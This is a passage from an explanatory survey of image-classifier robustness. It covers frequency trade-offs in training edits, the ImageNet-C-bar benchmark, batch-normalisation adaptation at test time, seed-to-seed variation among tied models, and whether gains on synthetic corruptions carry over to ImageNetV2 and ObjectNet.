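| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 52.4% | 47.9% | 58.8% |

Removing high frequencies improved scores on noise and frosted glass but lowered them on fog and contrast, and removing low frequencies did the reverse. Noise training raised the average score by 6.5 points but lowered the fog score by about 10 points and the contrast score by about 9. Someone who used the average to choose a network for a foggy harbour would therefore pick the wrong one.

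Rusak and colleagues saw a much smaller loss on fog, about two points. Their recipe kept half of each batch clean, which may have protected the network. But they tested on the released JPEG files, which may have hidden some of the loss. Ford and colleagues found a six-point loss on fog when they corrupted the images in memory, but not when they used those files. The loss was much larger with adversarial training, which also pushes networks towards low frequencies. A ResNet-152 trained this way classified 4.6% of foggy pictures correctly, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary ResNet-152.

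The frequency account fails for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog. If frequency were all that mattered, the network should have improved on fog, but its accuracy at the highest severity fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The team suggested that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy but needs the low ones, which contain most of the picture. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, later found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, so a result for one ResNet-50 may not hold for other networks.

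AutoAugment had the best average in the table and lost no accuracy on fog or contrast. Yin and colleagues took this as evidence that training with varied edits works better than training with a single kind of distortion, though they also found that AutoAugment made the network worse at some frequencies.

### Measuring how close training edits come to the test

Training on a varied set of edits might make a network robust in general, or it might just be more likely to include something that resembles each test corruption. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) set out to separate these possibilities. They first trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on blended copies of pictures with one type of edit, and tested them on motion blur, which was not among the training edits. The networks trained on geometric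 edits such as shifts improved considerably, while those trained on colour changes did not improve. Blending several shifted copies of a picture closely resembles blurring it, which may also be why AugMix did so well on motion blur.

To measure resemblance, the researchers needed a way to compare one edit with another. They took an ordinary trained network and used its last hidden layer, a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$ that summarises picture $x$ just before the network names a class. An edit or corruption $t$ is then represented by the average change it makes to those numbers over a sample of pictures:

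$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two transforms are close if they shift the summary in the same direction by the same amount, even if their code has nothing in common.

A training method produces many different edits, so the next choice was which of them to compare with a corruption. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, and found that error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. A few similar examples were enough. They therefore measured the distance from the corruption to the nearest training edit, and called it the minimal sample distance:

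$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample of edits from the training method $p_a$, and the formula averages over random versions of the corruption $p_c$. Suppose the summary were a single number, the corruption raised it by 9, and three training edits raised it by 0, 1 and 8. The average edit would raise it by 3, which is 6 away from the corruption, but the minimal sample distance would be only 1, from the edit that raised it by 8.

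The team then took nine common edits and trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets. Networks whose training edits came closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it, and the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Brightness was an exception, with little relation between the two. Adding sideways shifts brought the training edits much closer to motion blur but did little for impulse noise. Adding solarisation, which can produce scattered bright pixels, brought them much closer to impulse noise but did little for motion blur.

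### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues programmed 30 new corruptions and selected the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space, while keeping the new set about as hard as the old one for an ordinary network. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any of the special training methods performed. The resulting set, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C), includes a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, bright sparkles, and concentric waves.

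The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50, with all corruptions applied in memory. The last column is each method's improvement on the new set divided by its improvement on the old set, both measured against ordinary training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to random squares of each training image. The version of AutoAugment used here keeps its contrast edits.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the improvement that remained |
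|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Every special training method did worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the ranking changed. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were level on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was four points better on ImageNet-C-bar, where Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its gain. The broader methods kept more than half of their gains.

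Even those gains came mostly from a few corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the average error by 9.4 points, but about 85% of that came from blue sample noise, single-frequency noise and the concentric waves. The average improvement on the other seven corruptions was about two points, and there was none on sparkles or the checkerboard. It is also doubtful that blue sample noise counts as a new corruption. Mintun and colleagues admit that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and that their measure may have been wrong to give it a large distance.

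General difficulty is unlikely to explain why some networks that do well on ImageNet-C do worse on ImageNet-C-bar. Of five strong networks that did not owe their robustness mainly to edited training pictures, two had nearly the same error on both sets, with increases of 1.1 and 0.1 points on ImageNet-C-bar, and three did 2 to 3 points better on it.

The distance measure does not explain every result. Training on stylised images lost two-thirds of its benefit on the new set, even though those images look unlike the corruptions in either set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that repainting textures mainly helps with high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new set. They also chose the ten new corruptions to be dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, so the losses are probably larger than they would be for a typical new distortion.

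An improvement on ImageNet-C is therefore good evidence about corruptions that resemble the training edits or the benchmark, and weak evidence about the rest. Mintun and colleagues compare this to ordinary machine learning with a tiny dataset, where the training set is about ten kinds of edit and the test set is 15 kinds of corruption. Developers who try many training methods on so few cases can easily choose one that suits those cases. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C do little to prevent this, because each belongs to one of the same four families. Mintun and colleagues recommend using a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test.

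### When the distortions are known

It is still reasonable to train on likely distortions. Mintun and colleagues note that when developers know the corruptions in advance, they can simply add them to the training pictures. A factory whose inspection camera produces a particular kind of noise has good reason to do this, and it can work well. In experiments by Geirhos, Medina Temme and their co-authors, networks trained on noise outperformed people. The simulation does not have to be exact, because networks generalise between similar distortions, and only a small share of the training pictures has to resemble the pictures the network will face in use.

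The factory can then claim that its classifier handles that noise, but not corruption in general. It should test the claim on new pictures with the same noise. It should also test the other conditions the camera will be used in, because training on noise can make a network perform worse in fog or low contrast.

### Adapting to the corruption during the test

A network can also adjust to a distortion after training, without any labels. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, did this through batch normalisation, a step in ResNet-50 and many similar networks that keeps internal signals on a standard scale. For each signal $z$ it computes

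$$\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation. After training, the network normally keeps the values from its clean training pictures. Fog or noise shifts the signals, so the stored values no longer fit and every later layer receives input on the wrong scale.

The remedy is to measure the mean and variance again on the corrupted pictures and leave all the network's weights alone. With only a few pictures the new measurements are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues blend them with the old ones:

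$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}},$$

and the same for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of test pictures and $N$ sets how much to trust the training values. With $N=16$ and $n=8$, the training values get two-thirds of the weight.

| Network | mCE without adaptation | With 8 pictures at a time | With thousands of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
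| Ordinary and stylised images | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Adapting an ordinary ResNet-50 to eight unlabelled images gave it about the same score as AugMix training, and adapting it to a single image lowered its mCE to 71.4. All 25 standard networks tested also improved, typically by around 10 points. Outdated batch normalisation averages therefore caused part of the fragility that ImageNet-C had revealed. The results for two versions of ResNet-50 built without batch normalisation are consistent with this. They scored about 72, better than the ordinary network but worse than the adapted one.

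These scores measure something different from ordinary ImageNet-C scores, which test a network on single pictures with no information about the distortion. With adaptation, the network gets a batch of pictures that all have the same corruption at the same severity. Schneider and colleagues argue that this is realistic for a car in a sandstorm or a medical scanner with its own peculiarities, where the same distortion affects many pictures in a row. It is less realistic for a website where one user uploads a blurred picture and the next a noisy one. The averages also depend on what the pictures show, so a network that gets only pictures of empty road for an hour might adapt to the road as well as to the weather.

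The technique did not help networks trained on billions of Instagram pictures. A ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6 to 56.7. The same design with Instagram training stayed at about 51.7, and a larger one worsened slightly from 45.7 to 47.3. This form of adaptation probably matters less for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, which have also trained on huge web collections. Many of them are transformers, which usually normalise each picture using only that picture's statistics, so they have no stored averages to update.

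Other test-time adaptation methods do not depend on batch normalisation. For example, the view-generating method from *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) works on one image at a time, so it does not need a series of images with the same fault.

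## Models that tie on held-out accuracy and differ under stress tests

Training a network twice by the same method on the same images, but with different random seeds, gives two different networks. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it fixes the starting weights, the order of the training images and how the program crops each one. These networks usually have almost the same held-out accuracy, so developers tend to treat them as interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested that assumption in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), using ImageNet-C and ObjectNet among their stress tests.

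### Pipelines and tied models

A pipeline, in the 2022 journal version of the paper, is the full procedure for training and validating a model. Write $f_s$ for the network that a pipeline returns with seed $s$, and $A(f)$ for a network's held-out accuracy. The tied networks are

$$\mathcal{F}^*=\{f_s:\ A(f_s)\geq A_{\max}-\epsilon\},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the best accuracy the pipeline reaches and $\epsilon$ is a difference too small to matter. (Some researchers call a set of near-equal models a Rashomon set.) A stress test gives each network a second score, $T(f)$. If $T$ varies a lot within $\mathcal{F}^*$, the pipeline is underspecified with respect to that test. D’Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe this as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

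Suppose a collection contains only red mugs and blue bowls. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a mug's shape and −1 for a bowl's, and let $x_2$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue. A simple classifier computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and labels the object a mug if the result is positive. Shape and colour always agree in this collection, so a model may use either. The last column gives accuracy on mugs and bowls painted red or blue at random.

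| Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy with random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

Half of the repainted objects still have their usual colour, and every classifier gets those right. On the other half, shape and colour indicate different labels, and each classifier follows the feature it weights more heavily. A tiny difference in weights between the second and third classifiers therefore produces a 50-point gap in accuracy. Testing on more red mugs and blue bowls would not reveal this difference, however many were added.

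The boat and car examples were a different problem, because using the shortcut raised held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from such failures, which come from a mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use. In an underspecified pipeline, some of the tied models may behave well, but the pipeline has no way to identify them.

### Fifty ResNet-50s and thirty BiT models

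D'Amour and colleagues tested how much this matters for ImageNet classifiers by training 50 ResNet-50 networks from scratch, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that Google had already trained on 300 million images. All 30 started from the same pretrained network, so comparing them cannot show how much repeating the pretraining would change the results. Besides the seed, the copies differed in how the team set the last layer's starting weights, with ten runs for each of three schemes.

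The team tested every network on ObjectNet and reported results for four of ImageNet-C's corruptions at severity 5. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation across networks, which measures how far a typical network lies from the mean. The "chance limit" columns are calculated as explained below.

| Test images | ResNet-50 mean | Standard deviation | Chance limit | BiT mean | Standard deviation | Chance limit |
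|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% | 0.1 | 0.19 | 86.2% | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 0.18 | 55.5% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 0.13 | 46.2% | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 0.13 | 51.5% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 0.22 | 72.3% | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 0.32 | 52.0% | 0.5 | 0.37 |

Some spread would appear even if all the networks were equally good. On a picture that half of them get right, for instance, each network's answer is a coin toss, and some networks win more tosses than others. If a network's luck on one picture has no bearing on its luck on the next, the resulting standard deviation is at most

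$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the mean accuracy and $n$ the number of pictures, 50,000 for ImageNet and each corruption and 18,574 for ObjectNet. A spread well above this limit is evidence that some networks really are better than others.

ResNet-50's spread on pixelation is 13 times the limit. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would score roughly 25% and 14%. ResNet-50's spreads on contrast and motion blur are also five or six times the limit. BiT's largest spread is on contrast, at more than eight times the limit, so the corruption where the seed matters most depends on the network. Both networks have small spreads on brightness, and their held-out spreads are below the limit.

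D'Amour and Heller write that performance on some corruptions varied "orders of magnitude more" than on held-out images, but the largest ratio of standard deviations is about 20, for pixelation with ResNet-50 and contrast with BiT. These figures come from the highest severity, where an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies most images, and the spread could be much smaller at mild severities.

For ObjectNet, the limit is too loose to be conclusive because it ignores the many pictures that nearly every network gets right or nearly every network gets wrong. The team instead used a permutation test, which compares the observed spread with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the networks. On ObjectNet, random arrangements produced as large a spread only about 0.2% of the time for ResNet-50 and practically never for BiT. On held-out ImageNet pictures, they did so 20% and 47% of the time,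 respectively. The ObjectNet differences are therefore probably real but small, and they cannot explain much of the 40 to 45 point drop that Barbu and colleagues found between ImageNet and ObjectNet.

Replacing one network with another of the same type can leave overall accuracy on ObjectNet nearly unchanged but change many of the individual labels. On average, two of the ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16% of the held-out ImageNet pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures. For two BiT models, the figures were 6% and 25%.

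### Separating luck from real differences

With many more networks, it is possible to estimate the real differences directly. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of the networks that get picture $i$ wrong. If errors on different pictures are independent, chance contributes $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ for each picture, which is zero when all the networks agree on whether they are right and largest when half of them are wrong. Subtracting the total from the observed variance leaves an estimate of the variance in true accuracy:

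$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathrm{err}(f_s)\big)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

On the ImageNet validation images, observed accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.034 points. Chance therefore accounts for about 92% of the variance in held-out scores.

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
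|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.034 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 points |

These results partly support D'Amour and colleagues. The real differences between seeds are about five times as large on ObjectNet as on held-out images, and more than seven times as large on sketches. These differences are still modest, since the best and worst of 50 such networks would differ by only about 0.8 points in true accuracy on ObjectNet. Jordan did not use ImageNet-C, so this experiment does not test the much larger spreads for pixelation and contrast.

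Retraining with new seeds until the held-out score looks good improves the score without improving the model. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found that accuracy did not vary much between seeds, but that it was surprisingly easy to find a seed that did much better or worse than average. Jordan tested whether seeds that do well on some test images also do well on others by training 60,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 and splitting the test images into halves. The networks in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other.

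Fixing part of the randomness does not remove the variation either. In long training runs, Jordan found that varying only the starting weights, while keeping the image order and random augmentations fixed, produced about as much spread as varying everything. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 made two otherwise identical networks disagree on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with entirely different seeds. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.4 points when every source of randomness varied and 0.3 points when only the starting weights did.

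### Whether a good seed on one test is good on another

On ImageNet-C, D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between the networks' scores on different corruptions, and between those scores and held-out accuracy. None was clearly different from zero. These results give little support to the idea that some seeds produce networks that are more robust in general, which a developer could find with any convenient stress test. But 50 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A correlation whose 95% interval includes zero could still have a true value of about 0.5 with 50 networks, or 0.6 with 30.

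Held-out accuracy correlated somewhat more closely with ObjectNet accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (interval 0.13 to 0.71). BiT's scores vary so little that the expected gain in ObjectNet accuracy from choosing the best of the 30 on held-out images is only about half a point. The three schemes for the last layer may also have contributed to the correlation, if one of them was better on both held-out images and ObjectNet.

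With 1,000 networks, Jordan could measure much weaker relationships. Nine of the ten pairs of test sets, including ObjectNet with ImageNet-Sketch, had an $R^2$ below 0.01, meaning that a network's score on one set explained less than 1% of the variance in scores on the other. The exception was ImageNet-R with ImageNet-Sketch, at 0.14, probably because both contain many sketches.

Chance variation in scores makes such correlations look weaker than they are. Only about 8% of the variance in ImageNet validation scores reflects real differences between models, so even if true accuracies were perfectly correlated, the observed scores could give an $R^2$ of no more than about 0.08 with any other test. The underlying abilities may still be related, but the score a developer sees on one test is a poor predictor of the score on another.

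The same seeds can do well or badly on several tests when those tests check the same ability. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP models to judge whether two shapes were the same. Five runs of each model differed only in how the training examples were batched. In the two settings that generalised best, most runs did well on all three sets of unfamiliar shapes, while one or two did much worse on all three. This resembles the mugs and bowls example, where a classifier has either learned the right rule or not. Pixelation and low contrast damage a picture in different ways, so there is less reason to expect a seed that helps with one to help with the other.

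### How large the seed effect is in practice

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that favours the internal features a corruption changes least. Across eight ResNet-18s trained this way with different seeds, clean accuracy ranged from 68.2 to 68.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2 to 37.6%.

The range on ImageNet-C is more than ten times the range on clean images, though Yang and colleagues call this variation minimal. A difference of 3.4 points in accuracy corresponds to roughly 4 points of mCE, about as much as the method lowered the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 (from 76.7 to 72.4). The method also lowered the mCE of many other networks, which suggests the gain was not an accident, but one run of each method would be weak evidence for an improvement of that size. Part of the spread may come from the method itself, which alters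 some of the network's features at random.

The differences are far larger for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to an image within a set limit will alter the network's classification. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds, with 83 points between the best and the worst. These figures are for adversarial perturbations rather than ordinary corruptions, so they are not evidence of how much ImageNet-C scores vary.

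In other comparisons, the seed hardly matters. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and trained each model with three seeds. ResNet-50 scored 82.8% on the style left out of training, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across seeds. On the styles it was trained on, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. ConvNeXt-small, a newer network, scored 92.6% on the left-out style, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The study concluded that the spread was too small to affect its findings. That is reasonable for the ten-point gap between these two networks, but less so for the one-point gap between ResNet-101 (88.2%, standard deviation 0.9) and ResNet-152 (89.2%, standard deviation 0.5).

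### Choosing among tied models

Held-out accuracy is useful for rejecting bad models, and across networks of different designs it tends to rise together with accuracy on new photographs. But developers cannot use it to choose among networks that differ by a tenth of a point, mostly through luck. A developer who needs a classifier for pixelated pictures has to test the candidates on pixelated pictures. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best of 50 ResNet-50s would be expected to score about 5 points above the average, and nearly all of that lead should remain on new pictures with the same pixelation. The same approach on ObjectNet would gain less than half a point with networks like Jordan's, which would hardly justify training them.

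When a developer chooses the network with the best stress-test score, that score is partly luck, so the developer needs separate pictures to measure the chosen network. Scores on different corruptions are also only weakly correlated, so the network that handles pixelation best may be no better than average on motion blur. A developer who cares about both has to test both and decide how much each one matters, because the mCE simply weights all corruptions equally.

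A good stress-test result applies only to the trained network, or checkpoint, that was tested. If a company retrains with a new seed, the old result does not guarantee that the new network will do as well, even if the code, data and held-out accuracy are the same. D'Amour and Heller describe a network trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from training varied more between seeds than ordinary validation would have suggested. A hospital with that camera would need to test the exact checkpoint it planned to use, and test again after each retraining.

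Supporting a claim about a training method requires testing several networks trained with it. Suppose two methods are equally good and each network's pixelation score has a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With one network per method, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $2.4\sqrt2$, or 3.4 points, so one method would lead by at least 5 points about one time in seven. With five networks per method, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.5 points, and a lead that large would occur about once in a thousand comparisons.

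Another option is to average the tied networks' predictions. This helps when they make different mistakes, but it does not add the missing requirement. In the mugs and bowls example, a vote among three shape classifiers and two colour classifiers would score 100% on the held-out images, and so would a vote among two shape classifiers and three colour classifiers. With random colours, the first group would still be right every time, while the second would fall to 50%.

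*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) waits until test time to choose among candidate solutions, and adapts several of them to the corrupted images instead of one. When images arrived one at a time, its best version raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 54.0% to 66.3%. DeYO, an existing adaptation method, already reached 64.2%. The gain over DeYO ranged from 0.6 points on elastic stretching to 3.3 on shot noise and snow.

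## Whether corruption robustness carries over to new photographs

ImageNet-C consists of distorted versions of ImageNet's own photographs, so a low mCE doesn't show whether a network will also do better on new, undistorted photographs. A synthetic shift comes from editing existing images, as in ImageNet-C, while a natural shift comes from collecting different, unedited ones, as in ObjectNet. Around 2020, researchers began to debate whether gains on synthetic shifts carry over to natural ones. The debate grew out of an attempt to collect a new test set for ImageNet.

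### Collecting ImageNet's test images again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the steps that produced the ImageNet validation set. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals, gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions, and asked at least ten workers about each picture. They then chose ten pictures per class to form ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 pictures.

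Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. PNASNet-5L dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking barely moved, though. ResNet-152 was 21st on both sets and AlexNet was 64th on both. In percentage points, the scores lie close to the line

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}-20.2.$$

One suspect was tuning. For years, researchers had compared designs on the same 50,000 validation images, and they might have settled on designs that suited those images in particular. To test this, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts:

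$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_{\mathcal D})+(L_{\mathcal D}-L_{\mathcal D'})+(L_{\mathcal D'}-L_{S'}).$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new test images, and $L_{\mathcal D}$ and $L_{\mathcal D'}$ are the error rates the model would have on unlimited images from the old and new sources. The first bracket is the effect of tuning, the second is the difference between the sources, and the third is chance variation, which is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images.

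If tuning were to blame, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because they were the product of more tuning. They gained more, at 1.11 points for every point on the old set. That makes a difference between the sources the likely cause. (Tuning could still have cost every model the same amount, since an equal loss would not change the slope.)

Recht and colleagues then found that such a difference can be small. They built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures and removed wrong labels by hand. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who agree that it shows a given class. ImageNet's validation pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

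| How the team chose ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the frequencies of the original validation pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The pictures with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The first row is the set that most people mean by ImageNetV2. The choice of pictures alone changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. Nobody matched ObjectNet's photographs to ImageNet's in this way, so part of ObjectNet's 40 to 45 point drop may also come from pictures that are less typical of their class.

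The matching was also imperfect because only about ten workers judged each picture. A picture could reach a given frequency partly by luck, so two sets with equal measured frequencies may not be equally clear. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), cited by Hendrycks and colleagues in the DeepAugment paper, found a statistical bias in ImageNetV2 and estimated that correcting it would leave a drop of only 3.6 points.

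### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

When models follow a line this closely, a higher score on new photographs may only mean that the model is better in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) designed a measure to separate robustness from general accuracy. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, video frames and many corruptions. Seventy-eight of the models were standard, meaning they were trained only on ordinary ImageNet images and without any method aimed at robustness.

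For each natural shift, the team plotted the standard models' accuracy on the shifted pictures against their accuracy on ImageNet and fitted a curve, $\beta$. The curve becomes a straight line when each accuracy $p$ is converted to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted pictures minus the accuracy that the curve predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

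where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift. For ObjectNet, $\mathrm{acc}_1$ covers only the classes that the two collections share.

The line from Recht and colleagues is close enough to $\beta$ to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a network scores 76% on ImageNet and 64% on ImageNetV2, and a new training method raises these scores to 80% and 71%. The line predicts ImageNetV2 scores of $1.11\times76-20.2=64.2\%$ for the original network and 68.6% for the retrained one, so effective robustness rises from −0.2 to 2.4 points. Of the seven points gained on ImageNetV2, 4.4 are expected from the higher ImageNet score, and the other 2.6 are the gain in effective robustness.

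Taori and colleagues call the full seven points relative robustness, and they consider a method useful only if it improves both measures. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for adversarial perturbations, often improved only one. In one test, the team scored networks by their worst answer across neighbouring video frames. The adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they lost less accuracy than their low starting accuracy predicted. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, so a user would still have been better off without the training.

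Some papers from 2026 use "effective robustness" for a simpler measure, accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The two measures can give opposite impressions. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet keeps 78% of its ImageNet accuracy and the much newer NASNet-A-Large 88%, which looks like a large gain in robustness. Their distances from the fitted curve are −0.3 and 0.5 points, so the rise in ImageNet accuracy predicts almost all of that gain. A value such as 0.88 or 88% is probably the ratio, since distances from the curve are usually a few points and can be negative.

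### Little transfer to ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

The table gives some of Taori and colleagues' results. The corruption column averages over more kinds of corruption than the 15 in ImageNet-C.

| Model and training | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and stylised images | 74.6% | 47.9% | 0.6 |
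| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50, four of ImageNet-C's corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram images | 82.7% | 60.8% | 1.6 |

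DeepAugment and AugMix together raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by nearly 17 points. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by 0.7 points, but its accuracy there rose by only about a third of a point because its accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly. Across all nonstandard models, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

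For ObjectNet, the correlation was about zero (−0.01 by one calculation and 0.06 by another). The standard models also lie close to a curve there ($r^2$ of 0.95), so a network's ObjectNet score depends mostly on its ImageNet score. Training on edited pictures did not change that. This would be expected if many of the errors come from pose, viewpoint and framing, which noise and blur leave unchanged.

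Robustness to individual corruptions did not reliably predict robustness on new photographs either. Robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of 0.48 with effective robustness on ObjectNet when measured on ImageNet-C's released files, but 0.11 when Taori and colleagues generated the same corruption in memory. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes also gained almost nothing on ImageNetV2.

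Video frames were a partial exception. The correlation with corruption robustness was 0.61 on one collection of frames and 0.52 on another, from YouTube. Training ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points. This may be because online video is heavily compressed, though Taori and colleagues left the cause open. It is therefore risky to treat natural shifts as a single kind, because some of them contain the same damage that the corruption programs imitate.

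The only method that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied collections, and it did not always work. The network trained on 300 million Google images was no better than the curve predicted. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data narrowed the drop in accuracy from the expected 8.6 points to 7.5. Taori and colleagues also shrank ImageNet's training set, down to a thirty-second of the images in each class or to an eighth of the classes. Accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the curve. The number of images therefore does not seem to produce the gains, at least up to ImageNet's size, and variety is a likelier cause.

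### Drawings, blurry photographs and shopfronts

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the finding using four new datasets. One, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos. ImageNet's organisers had told workers to exclude drawings and paintings, so networks trained on ImageNet had seen few of them. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary pictures from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

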